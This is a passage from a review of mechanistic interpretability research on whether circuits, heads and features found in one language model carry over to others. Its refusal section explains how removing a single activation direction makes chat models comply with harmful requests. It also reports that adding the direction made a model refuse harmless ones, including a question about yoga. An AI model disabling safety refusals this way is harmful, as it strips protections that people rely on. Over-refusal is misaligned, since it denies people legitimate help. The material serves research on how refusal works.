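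Restoring the early MLPs had a large effect in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, but in Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, the large effect came from restoring early attention.

The second test, severing, asks which route the restored information takes. The researchers again restore an activation in the noisy run, but hold one attention or MLP part at its noisy value so that nothing restored can pass through it. If the effect shrinks, the information was passing through that part. They severed the layers where the restoration effect was most concentrated, which reduced it by these amounts:

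| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, which contradicts the first, Qwen relies on its MLPs about as much as Llama does, and GPT-2 XL is the model that relies most on attention.

The third test, knockout, sets the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers, without adding noise. It then measures what share of the model's 50 most likely tokens are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early MLPs greatly reduced this share in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, knocking out early attention also greatly reduced it.

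Choe and colleagues trust knockout more than severing, because information that can't get through attention in one layer may get through in another. This is plausible, and blocking five layers at once leaves fewer other routes. But knockout is crude. Setting outputs to zero gave Wang and colleagues noisy results in GPT-2 small, and a model can produce words related to Wallmerod without having information about which country Wallmerod is in.

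Early attention in Qwen might also perform a step needed before recall, such as joining the several tokens of a name into one subject. Choe and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 100 sentences with single-token subjects. In the restoration results, Qwen still relied more on early attention than the GPT models did, so joining tokens can't be the whole explanation.

The results are less consistent across the full set of 17 models than across the four in the table. Across the Qwen family, restoration pointed to early MLPs as well as early attention. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large. In Llama 3.2 3B, restoration pointed to the MLPs, while knockout pointed to attention. The safer conclusion is therefore that Qwen models use early attention for recall more than most GPT and Llama models do, not that they store their facts there.

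Seventeen models also sounds like more independent evidence than it is. DeepSeek made its four small models by training existing Qwen and Llama models further on the output of its much larger R1 model. Three of the four are Qwen models underneath, so eight of the 17 models descend from Qwen2.5. The DeepSeek models are more useful as a test of what further training changes. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B recalled facts mainly through early MLPs, as Llama 3.1 8B itself does, so the extra training seems to have left that pattern in place. (The seven-billion-parameter one built on Qwen gave inconsistent results.)

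The difference could matter for editing facts in models, since popular editing methods rewrite MLP weights. Choe and colleagues suggest that edits to Qwen models should target attention more. That would need testing, because Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where tracing locates a fact isn't necessarily the best layer to edit.

### Facts that conflict with the prompt

In 2024, Francesco Ortu and colleagues studied how language models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact the model knows. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either recall "Apple" or copy "Google" from the prompt. In GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, a few specialised attention heads seemed to determine which answer the model gave.

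Dotsinski and colleagues first had to correct the prompt sets. The original study used about 10,000 prompts for each model, all of which the model was supposed to answer correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first in only 5,179 of its prompts, and Pythia in 9,137. After they pooled and refiltered the prompts, Llama 3.1 8B had 13,120 usable ones, Pythia 6.9B had 10,697 and GPT-2 small had 6,098.

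The main result held in the first two models. In GPT-2 small, the important heads are head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 (counting from zero). They attend to "Google" and lower its score, so the model answers "Apple" more often. Wang and colleagues had already found both heads in the IOI circuit and called them negative name movers. When Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of factual answers rose from 5% to 46%. In Pythia 6.9B, three heads in layers 17, 20 and 21 play a similar role.

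In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, one head in layer 27 strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the factual answer was spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or multiplying the attention of the two most helpful heads by five, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether Llama's heads are less specialised or the method failed to find the specialised ones. They ranked heads with the logit lens, which converts a head's output or an intermediate activation into token scores as if it came from the last layer. This works only if the model already represents its prediction in the format used by the last layer. In Llama, the lens showed almost nothing for the first 15 layers, and the last layer alone supplied about half of the final scores. One way to decide without the lens would be to change each of Llama's 1,024 heads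 in turn and record the answers.

Within GPT-2 small, the result was also narrower than it first appeared. The table shows the share of the model's answers that gave the fact rather than the false statement, excluding the few that gave neither.

| Prompt | Heads unchanged | Attention of the two heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Redefine" | 5% | 46% |
| Begins with "Review" | 2% | 31% |
| Begins with "Validate" | 6% | 50% |
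| "Redefine", then a question | 50% | 94% |

In the last row, the prompt ends with "What company developed iPhone? Answer:" and no longer repeats the false sentence. This rewording had about as much effect as changing the heads. The comparison is inexact because the question set had 4,329 prompts and included only questions that GPT-2 small could answer when nothing contradicted the fact. With the heads changed, GPT-2 small also gave more than 1,300 answers that were neither the true answer nor the false one ("Apple" and "Google" in this example), and the 94% figure excludes them.

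The subject of the prompt also mattered. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of those contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Boosting the two heads made the model favour the fact in those two categories and in internet and telecoms, but it still favoured the false statement in all the others. The most influential heads also differed slightly between categories. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts separately for each model, so Llama may have been tested on a different mix of subjects, which could explain some of its weaker response.

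### How many heads a task depends on

A circuit is easier to study if a few components account for most of the model's performance on a task. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on IOI, factual recall and induction. In the induction task, the model sees a random sequence containing A followed by B, then A again, and has to predict B. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to remove 80% of the model's performance.

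| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts this model knew | Facts all three in the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

In models of about 1.5 billion parameters, induction requires 22 ablations for Pythia and 6 for Qwen2.5. For facts that every model in the family can recall, the figures are 50 and 1. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention (GQA), which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia doesn't, and concludes that many large modern models may be easier to study than people assume.

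But one ablation removes much more of a Qwen model than of a Pythia model. It removes a single head in Pythia, whereas in Qwen it removes a key-value head that serves six ordinary heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two. Venkatesh lists the five most important IOI heads for each model, and in every Qwen model all five share one key-value head. That is what one would expect if ablating any of them removed the same shared values.

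A fairer comparison is the share of all removable heads. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16, or 384. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 28 layers of 2 shared heads, or 56. For induction that gives

$$\frac{22}{384} \approx 5.7\% \quad \text{for Pythia}, \qquad \frac{6}{56} \approx 10.7\% \quad \text{for Qwen},$$

assuming that the six ablations hit six different shared heads. For IOI the shares are 0.5% and 1.8%. Measured this way, Pythia is the more concentrated model on both tasks. Only the difference in factual recall survives, at 13% for Pythia and 1.8% for Qwen on the facts each family shares.

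The result for factual recall has a different problem. In each of the two larger Qwen models, the decisive heads for facts and for IOI are in the same sharing group in layer 0, the first layer. All later layers build on layer 0's output, so removing those heads may damage the model's handling of text in general. With layer 0's attention ablated, accuracy on facts fell to 2% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5% in the largest.

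Venkatesh ran a control for IOI by ablating a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that not every head is essential, but it doesn't show that the layer 0 heads have a specific role. A better control would test whether the damaged model can still predict ordinary text. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ablating the top IOI head reversed the preference for the right name. That looks more specific than general damage, but a broadly damaged model might also favour the name that appears twice.

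The smallest Qwen model would be better evidence, because its critical heads are elsewhere, in layer 23 for IOI and layer 4 for factual recall. However, the paper's table gives one ablation for factual recall in this model, while its text gives eight. The text also describes a sudden "phase transition" between the smallest Qwen model and the larger ones. If the table is right, the location of the critical head changes with size, but the number of ablations does not.

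The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. In the factual task, Pythia had to complete sentences, while Qwen answered questions. Dotsinski and colleagues' findings from turning sentences into questions are a reason to take that difference seriously. The result also depends on which facts are tested. Pythia-6.9B needed 4 ablations on the 357 facts it knew, but 93 on the 84 easier ones that all three Pythia models knew.

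### Does GQA explain the differences?

Choe and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B recalls facts through early MLPs, like GPT-2 XL, even though it uses GQA. GQA alone therefore can't explain why Qwen relies more on early attention. Choe and colleagues also compared the models' MLP widths, numbers of heads and vocabularies, but none of these separated the models that rely on early MLPs from those that rely more on early attention. For example, Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is much closer in size to Qwen's 151,936 than to GPT-2's 50,257.

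This doesn't refute Venkatesh directly, because the two studies measured different things. A model could recall facts mainly through MLPs and still concentrate its attention work in a few heads. The Llama 3.1 8B results come closer to testing Venkatesh's explanation, since that model also uses GQA. Dotsinski and colleagues found its heads less specialised than those of Pythia 6.9B, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. However, they changed where individual heads attend, which leaves the shared values intact for the other heads in the group, whereas Venkatesh removed the values themselves. The same GQA model could therefore appear to spread its attention work across many heads when their attention is changed, but to concentrate it in a few when values are removed.

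*CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software library for finding and testing circuits, compares six model families using the same procedure. It ranked the attention heads and MLPs in each model by attribution patching with integrated gradients, kept the top 70%, and set the rest to zero. A score of 1 means the remaining part does the task as well as the whole model.

| Model | Attention | IOI | Greater-than |
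|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Multi-head | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Multi-head | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | Multi-head | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Grouped-query | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Grouped-query | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Grouped-query | 0.80 | 0.96 |

On IOI, two of the three GQA models have the lowest scores when everything outside the circuit is removed, and the third, Qwen, has the second-highest. If GQA made circuits compact, all three should score well. The scores also aren't fixed for each model family, since Gemma 2 2B comes last on IOI and third on greater-than.

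Most of these differences disappeared when the library replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with those from a contrasting sentence, instead of with zeros. On this gentler test, all twelve scores were 0.91 or higher. Used alone, it would suggest that the circuits work equally well in all six families, whereas the harsher test alone would suggest that the method had failed on Gemma. Keeping 70% of the components is also a lenient standard for a circuit, and tests like these don't show whether the heads inside it do the same jobs in different models.

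Settling the question would require ablating equal shares of two matched models, one with GQA and one without. Until someone runs that test, the evidence better supports a difference between Qwen2.5 and Pythia than a general difference between GQA models and others.

### Steering methods that worked on the first models

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. If a steering method relies on a claim about how models work, trying the method on many models indirectly tests the claim. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried three such methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

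One of the methods, DoLa, is based on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. It uses the logit lens to read a prediction from an earlier layer, then favours tokens whose probability has risen since that layer. The original tests used only the first generation of Llama. DoLa raised the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter model from that generation on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 26% to 32%. It raised Pythia 6.9B's accuracy from 23% to 26%, made no difference to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and reduced the accuracy of the largest Qwen2 from 44% to 39%.

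Da Silva and colleagues then compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers across layers. In the models they plotted, both stayed low until the same layer, where they rose sharply. An earlier layer gives little help in telling the answers apart if neither has appeared yet. They wondered whether a second stage of training on better data, which many recent models receive, caused this pattern, but OLMo already showed it after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage.

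Another method uses function vectors. When a prompt contains examples such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo", the model identifies the task as naming capitals. Eric Todd and colleagues found that about ten attention heads carry most of the information about the task in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the function vector. Adding it to the residual stream makes the model name capitals without any examples.

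Da Silva and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. They counted the vector as successful if it gave the model at least 90% of the accuracy it achieved with five examples. The vector succeeded in 20% of model-task combinations with the original settings, and in 52% after they searched for the best strength and number of heads.

Part of the failure therefore came from using settings chosen for the first models. But some of the settings that worked contradict the claim that a few heads carry the task. When a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model was tested on naming capitals, the vector had no effect with fewer than 128 heads, and results kept improving up to 512, half the model's total. Translation from English needed more heads than translation into English, which worked with few.

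Da Silva and colleagues also looked for a design trait that would predict where the methods fail. They compared depth, width, vocabulary, context length and the number of key-value heads, among other traits, and found no clear pattern. Only Gemma 2 9B stood out. Unlike in the other models, the logit lens shows nearly all the probability on one token in its early layers. They connect this with distillation, which Google used to train the model, but they had only this one example.

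### Features first found in Gemma 2

Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had used the Gemma Scope SAEs to find a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active for films, cities, songs and basketball players the model can recall facts about, and another that is active for those it can't. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version decline nearly all questions about unfamiliar names. This suggested that the feature determines whether the model answers.

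In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) ran a better experiment on the original model, Gemma 2 2B, and showed that this conclusion goes too far even for that model. To steer the model, Ferrando and colleagues had added a vector about twice as long as the activation. Che and Li reproduced the strong effect, but when they set the feature to values it takes on ordinary questions, the model's tendency to answer barely changed.

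They then compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.1 8B, and for this they didn't use SAEs. In each model they took the average activation for unknown names, subtracted the average for known ones, and treated the difference as a direction that might represent "unknown". They tested it with pairs of questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. Installation copies the direction's value from the unknown case into the known one:

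$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{rise in refusals to answer when the value is installed}}{\text{natural difference between unknown and known}}.$$

A score of 1 means the copied value reproduces the whole difference. Removal instead measures how much of the difference disappears.

The results were opposite in the two models. In Llama, installing the direction had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, so the direction can make the model decline, but the model can also decline without it. Llama may carry the same information in several places, so that losing one makes little difference. In Gemma, removing the direction had the stronger effect and installing it did little, which suggests that the direction contributes but isn't enough by itself. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's replication on Qwen, in which steering single features did not bring the model's confidence closer to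 its accuracy, and ablating several made it invent more answers.

Comparing SAE features across families is harder, because the dictionaries differ along with the models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the simplest case its authors could choose, features that respond to a single word and its variants. Deleting such a feature usually lowered the model's score for that word in every family, but the effect on the word's rank differed. With the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2, the word stayed near its previous rank after 62% to 71% of deletions. With the Llama Scope SAEs, it did so after 96% to 98%, possibly because other features compensated for the missing one.

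This might be a difference between Gemma and Llama, or between the two sets of SAEs. The experiments used Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model derived from Llama, although the abstract describes a contrast "on the same base model". Comparisons within a single model show that the choice of SAE can matter a lot. In Gemma 3 1B, the word kept its rank after 91% of deletions with Google's SAEs and 68% with a set trained by independent researchers. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Gemma 2 and Llama. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the figures for the same two types of SAE were 71% and 68%.

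Cho and colleagues suspect the training recipe, and they advise researchers to repeat causal tests whenever they switch to another family of SAEs.

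## Which findings held across models?

Some mechanisms recur across models. The best documented is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Researchers have also found much the same circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and Pythia. They have also found a way of switching refusals on and off that works in five families of chat models. How well a finding holds depends partly on how it is worded. The claim that transformers contain induction heads has held up much better than the claim that induction heads are how large models learn from examples in a prompt.

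### Two heads that continue a pattern

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Green" and "Mrs" appears again a page later. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Green" next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Green" also records that "Mrs" came before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with this stored information, attends to the match at "Green" and copies "Green" into the prediction.

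If $t_i$ is the current token, the induction head attends to an earlier position $j$ where

$$t_{j-1} = t_i,$$

and raises the probability of $t_j$. The rule works for any tokens, so researchers can test for it with random ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. They then measured how much of a head's attention went from each repeated token to the one that had followed it the first time.

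A standard model with one layer can't do this, because the induction head needs the other head's output. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 of Anthropic's models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in the standard models with two or more layers and in none with only one. They also changed the design so that a head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, which removes the need for a previous token head. Even one-layer models then became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

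All 34 models came from one company, which trained each only once. But Yin and Steinhardt also found induction heads in 12 public models: seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Scores on the random-token test were similar across sizes. These results are strong evidence that induction heads are common in transformers that process text from left to right.

Different computations can still produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another method in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and copies its position, say 40, to the current token. The induction head then adds one and attends to position 41, where "Green" is. This method needs GPT-2's position vectors, which Pythia, Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen2.5 don't have. Someone who had worked out only this method would correctly describe what induction heads do in Llama,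 but would probably be wrong about how they do it.

### What induction heads are for

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that, even in large models, induction heads account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a prompt. They ablated heads only in small models and described their evidence for large ones as correlational.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads by ablating each type in models of up to seven billion parameters. Their main test gave a model ten worked examples of a task, then a new case to answer. Function vector heads carry information about the task that the examples illustrate. Heads that score highly as one type tend to score fairly highly as the other, so it is easy to credit the wrong type. To separate them, they ablated induction heads that were not among the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa.

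In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then did little more harm than ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads did much more. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally. A conclusion drawn from that model alone would not have held for Pythia-6.9B, even though EleutherAI trained both on the same text.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, ablating induction heads does more harm than ablating function vector heads in models with more than about 345 million parameters, though the gap narrows as models grow. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones.

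The two types of head also seem related. In Pythia, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000, and many function vector heads start out as induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that three of the heads that mattered most for its tasks in GPT-J also behaved like induction heads on random tokens, while several other important heads did not.

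### The IOI circuit in a second family

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether circuits stay the same across model sizes and throughout training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied IOI, greater-than and two grammatical tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and "is" or "are" to match a subject. At each of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

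For IOI, they also tested whether the models use the algorithm that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. It has three steps: detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, and output the other name. For each step they calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads of the expected types}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could affect this step}}.$$

The ratio was above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the other two. The ratios stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, and they were also high in the larger models. The analysis excluded Pythia-70M because it never learns the task. The algorithm therefore holds in a second model family, with different training data and a different arrangement of layers. But a ratio just above 50% leaves almost half the effect on that step unexplained, so the models could also be using methods that nobody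 has described.

The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Training continued to 300 billion, so the head was a name mover for about 9% of the run. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held up.

The models mostly used the same types of head, but Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that has already appeared, hinder the right answer in GPT-2 small but help it in Pythia, where they mainly lower the score of the wrong name. Larger models also used more components, apparently because more heads do the same job. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

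Tigges and colleagues warn that models may solve harder tasks with a greater variety of algorithms. The Pythia models they studied were also trained on the same data, so agreement between sizes is weak evidence of what models trained on different data would do. Later comparisons of IOI in more model families, such as the one in *CircuitKIT*, measured how well circuits perform the task but not whether their heads carry out the same three steps.

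### Timing and position across seeds

Trott then studied a simpler mechanism, the previous token head, in the 576 versions of Pythia mentioned earlier (nine seeds and 16 checkpoints at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters). Trott ran each version on sentences from ten English stories. A head's score was the share of a token's attention that goes to the token just before it, averaged over all tokens in a sentence except the first.

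Trott took the highest-scoring head in each model at each checkpoint and fitted a single curve to all the scores, with training step as the only predictor. The curve explained 95% of the variation. Over training, the scores of models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier and faster, and they ended up attending more strongly to the previous token.

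These figures make the agreement look somewhat closer than it is. All the models start without such heads and end with strong ones, so their curves would correlate highly if the rise came at roughly the same time. The next checkpoint after step 512 is at step 1,000, so two models whose heads formed 200 steps apart could also look identical. Still, the fitted curve places the onset between steps 512 and 2,000, a narrow window in a 143,000-step run.

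The position of the previous token heads was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest ones tended to be in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they showed only some tendency towards the middle layers. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not ablate them, so the experiment doesn't show that they have the same function in every copy.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found a similar pattern for ambiguous words such as "lamb", which is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott looked for attention heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, this attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that showed it most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

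Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 2 to do the same job in another copy. The order of the layers does matter, and the seeds agree on it more than it might seem. If the key head were equally likely to form in any of the six layers, the chance that all nine seeds would use the same two layers is at most

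$$15 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{6}\right)^9 \approx 0.0008,$$

since there are 15 possible pairs of layers. Training therefore narrows down where this head forms without fixing the layer.

The heads' behaviour also depends on model size. When Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in Pythia-14M attended mostly to "of", so it was probably little more than a previous token head. In Pythia-410M, several heads still attended to "friendly". But ablating the main heads harmed Pythia-410M's performance about 30 times less than Pythia-14M's. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and some of the others may do the same work.

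### Refusal in 13 chat models

Evidence from several model families is stronger than evidence from several sizes of Pythia, because different developers make different choices about data and design. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They came from five families and four developers: four Qwen models, three Llama 2, two Llama 3, two Yi and two first-generation Gemma.

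They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated the difference between its average activations:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They did this at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, then used separate examples to choose the most effective candidate. To remove the direction, they subtracted its contribution from every activation $x$ in the residual stream:

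$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding $r$ at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The same procedure for finding a refusal direction worked in all 13 models, but each model has its own direction, which would be meaningless in a model with different activations, just as an SAE would be. Arditi and colleagues searched for the best candidate in each model, so their result shows that every model has at least one direction that controls refusal, but doesn't rule out others.

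*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later described a cone of directions that control refusal, formed by combining several basic directions. Adding dimensions to the cone weakened its effect on refusal sooner in smaller Qwen2.5 models than in larger ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites a 2025 result by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

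*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the finding extends to other reasons for declining. Its 11 categories include hate speech, requests with missing information and tasks the model can't perform. The tests used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, both from the original study, as well as Gemma 2 9B. Adding any category's direction had nearly the same effect: the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. Which direction was added mainly affected how the models refused, such as whether they cited a policy or asked for more information.

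The directions themselves were different. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. That sounds like partial agreement, but the method could produce it by itself. For ten of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues took the harmless prompts from the same pool. Suppose two categories' averages and the harmless average differ from a common centre by $a$, $b$ and $n$, which have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The similarity is then

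$$\frac{(a-n)\cdot(b-n)}{\|a-n\|\,\|b-n\|} = \frac{\|n\|^2}{2\|n\|^2} = 0.5,$$

even though the two categories have nothing in common. What the directions share might therefore be little more than a move away from ordinary requests, which could also explain why they have such similar effects.

The ablations are more informative. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the four categories that involved missing information or tasks beyond their abilities. When Joad and colleagues calculated one direction from a mixture of all 11 categories, removing it suppressed refusals broadly in all three models. The original finding therefore holds for the kind of harmful requests Arditi and colleagues tested, but removing their direction doesn't stop every kind of refusal.

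Joad and colleagues also used SAEs to look for features behind the different kinds of refusal. They found a shared core of features and others specific to certain categories. They did this only for Gemma and Llama, because they found no published SAE for their version of Qwen.

The most effective layer was near the middle in all three models: layer 20 of 42 in Gemma, 16 of 32 in Llama and 14 of 32 in Qwen. These locations are approximate. Arditi and colleagues had chosen layer 17 in the same Qwen model, and Joad and colleagues used layer 12 in Llama when removing refusals instead of adding them.

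### From behaviour to location

The findings can be compared at four levels: what the model does, the algorithm it uses, the types of component involved and where those components are.

| Finding | Behaviour | Algorithm | Component type | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated sequences | Standard models with two or more layers | Matching the preceding token; GPT-2 also seems to use positions | Induction heads in all of them | Mostly early to middle layers |
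| IOI | GPT-2 small, and Pythia from 160M up | The same three steps | Mostly the same; no duplicate token heads in Pythia-160M | Heads change during a single training run |
| Telling word senses apart | All Pythia sizes, but poorly in 14M | Not established | Heads that attend to the deciding word, more reliably in 410M | Layer 3 or 4 in 14M, depending on the seed |
| Refusing harmful requests | All 13 chat models | One direction is enough to control it, but others also work | Not established | Near the middle in the three models compared |

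Models tend to agree most in their behaviour and least in where the components responsible for it are located. This is partly because researchers choose tasks their models can do and leave out models that fail, as Tigges and colleagues did with Pythia-70M. Broad descriptions are also easier to match than specific ones. Many different circuits could carry out the three steps of IOI, but "head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160M" refers to a single component.

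Component types and algorithms don't always carry over between models together. GPT-2 has heads that pass the usual test for induction heads but may find their target by a different algorithm. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Pythia-160M carries out the same three steps without one of the usual types of head.

Timing held across models better than location did, and there is some evidence for it outside Pythia. Induction heads form in Pythia at about step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues found that they form at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in Anthropic's models, which used different data and a different way of representing position. Outside researchers can't make the same comparison for Gemma 2, Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 without early training checkpoints.

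## What does a result in a few models say about the rest?

Researchers have looked for induction heads in several dozen models and found them in every one with a standard design and at least two layers. The claim that "language models" have induction heads also covers models nobody has looked inside, including closed commercial models and models not yet trained. Whether that generalisation is justified depends on how the untested models relate to the tested ones, and on what counts as the same mechanism in two models.

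### Which models is a finding about?

Trott distinguishes between studying a model to describe that particular model and studying it to learn about models in general. A company that wants to know why its own chatbot refuses harmless requests needs only the first kind of study. Most interpretability papers seem to aim for the second, so the model they study is a sample, and readers need to know which population of models it represents.

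Trott defines a model instance as

$$m_{A,\theta,D},$$

where $A$ is the architecture, $\theta$ the initial parameters and $D$ the training data. GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B differ in all three. Two Pythia-160M runs with different seeds have the same architecture and the same text, but start from different parameters. Trott notes that one could add further items to the definition, such as the prompts. The amount of training also matters: head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160M is a name mover after 20 billion tokens but not after 300 billion.

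This definition picks out individual models but doesn't supply a reference class, the group of models to which a finding should extend. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, uses learned position vectors, was trained on web pages and processes text from left to right, and each of these properties puts it in a different group. A head that works by using position vectors should appear only in models that have them, while a head that works without them could be far more common. The right group therefore depends on what causes the mechanism, and for most mechanisms nobody knows the cause. Size, depth, data and initial parameters all have some influence, but no theory yet predicts which mechanisms two models will share.

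Trott argues that researchers would still need such a theory to describe how results differ between models and why, even if automated tools let them search each new model for a circuit instead of guessing. Outsiders also can't run these tools on closed models.

### Five ways for two circuits to match

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 in layer 4. In "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", these heads link "quick" and "brown" to "fox", and "lazy" to "dog". The head numbers are arbitrary and won't carry over to another model, but the two models' circuits could match in five other ways.

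| Type of match | What a researcher might say about the noun phrase heads |
|---|---|
| Functional | In both models, ablating them makes the model lose track of which adjective belongs to which noun. |
| Developmental | In both models, they form after about 2 billion tokens of training. |
| Positional | In both models, they are about halfway through the layers. |
| Relational | In both models, they use information from previous token heads in an earlier layer. |
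| Configurational | In both models, their weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights. |

Trott considers only the functional match strictly necessary, but thinks the other four strengthen the case that two circuits are the same. Induction heads match in the first four ways across at least some models, and Trott knew of no study that had tested the fifth. But two circuits can match functionally and still use different algorithms, as with the GPT-2 heads that seem to find their target by its position. Of the five comparisons, checking the relations between heads is the most likely to reveal such a difference, because the earlier head passes on different information in each algorithm.

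A finding can generalise in one of these ways and not in another. *What, Where, and How* (2026) used the same method to find the layers where a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model represent the structure of computer code, such as a loop in Python. These were early layers in DeepSeek and late layers in Qwen, so the paper calls the location "a per-model fact, not a general one". Two models are too few to show which location is more common, but enough to refute a general claim that code structure is found early. Both results are still consistent with the claim that models represent code structure somewhere.

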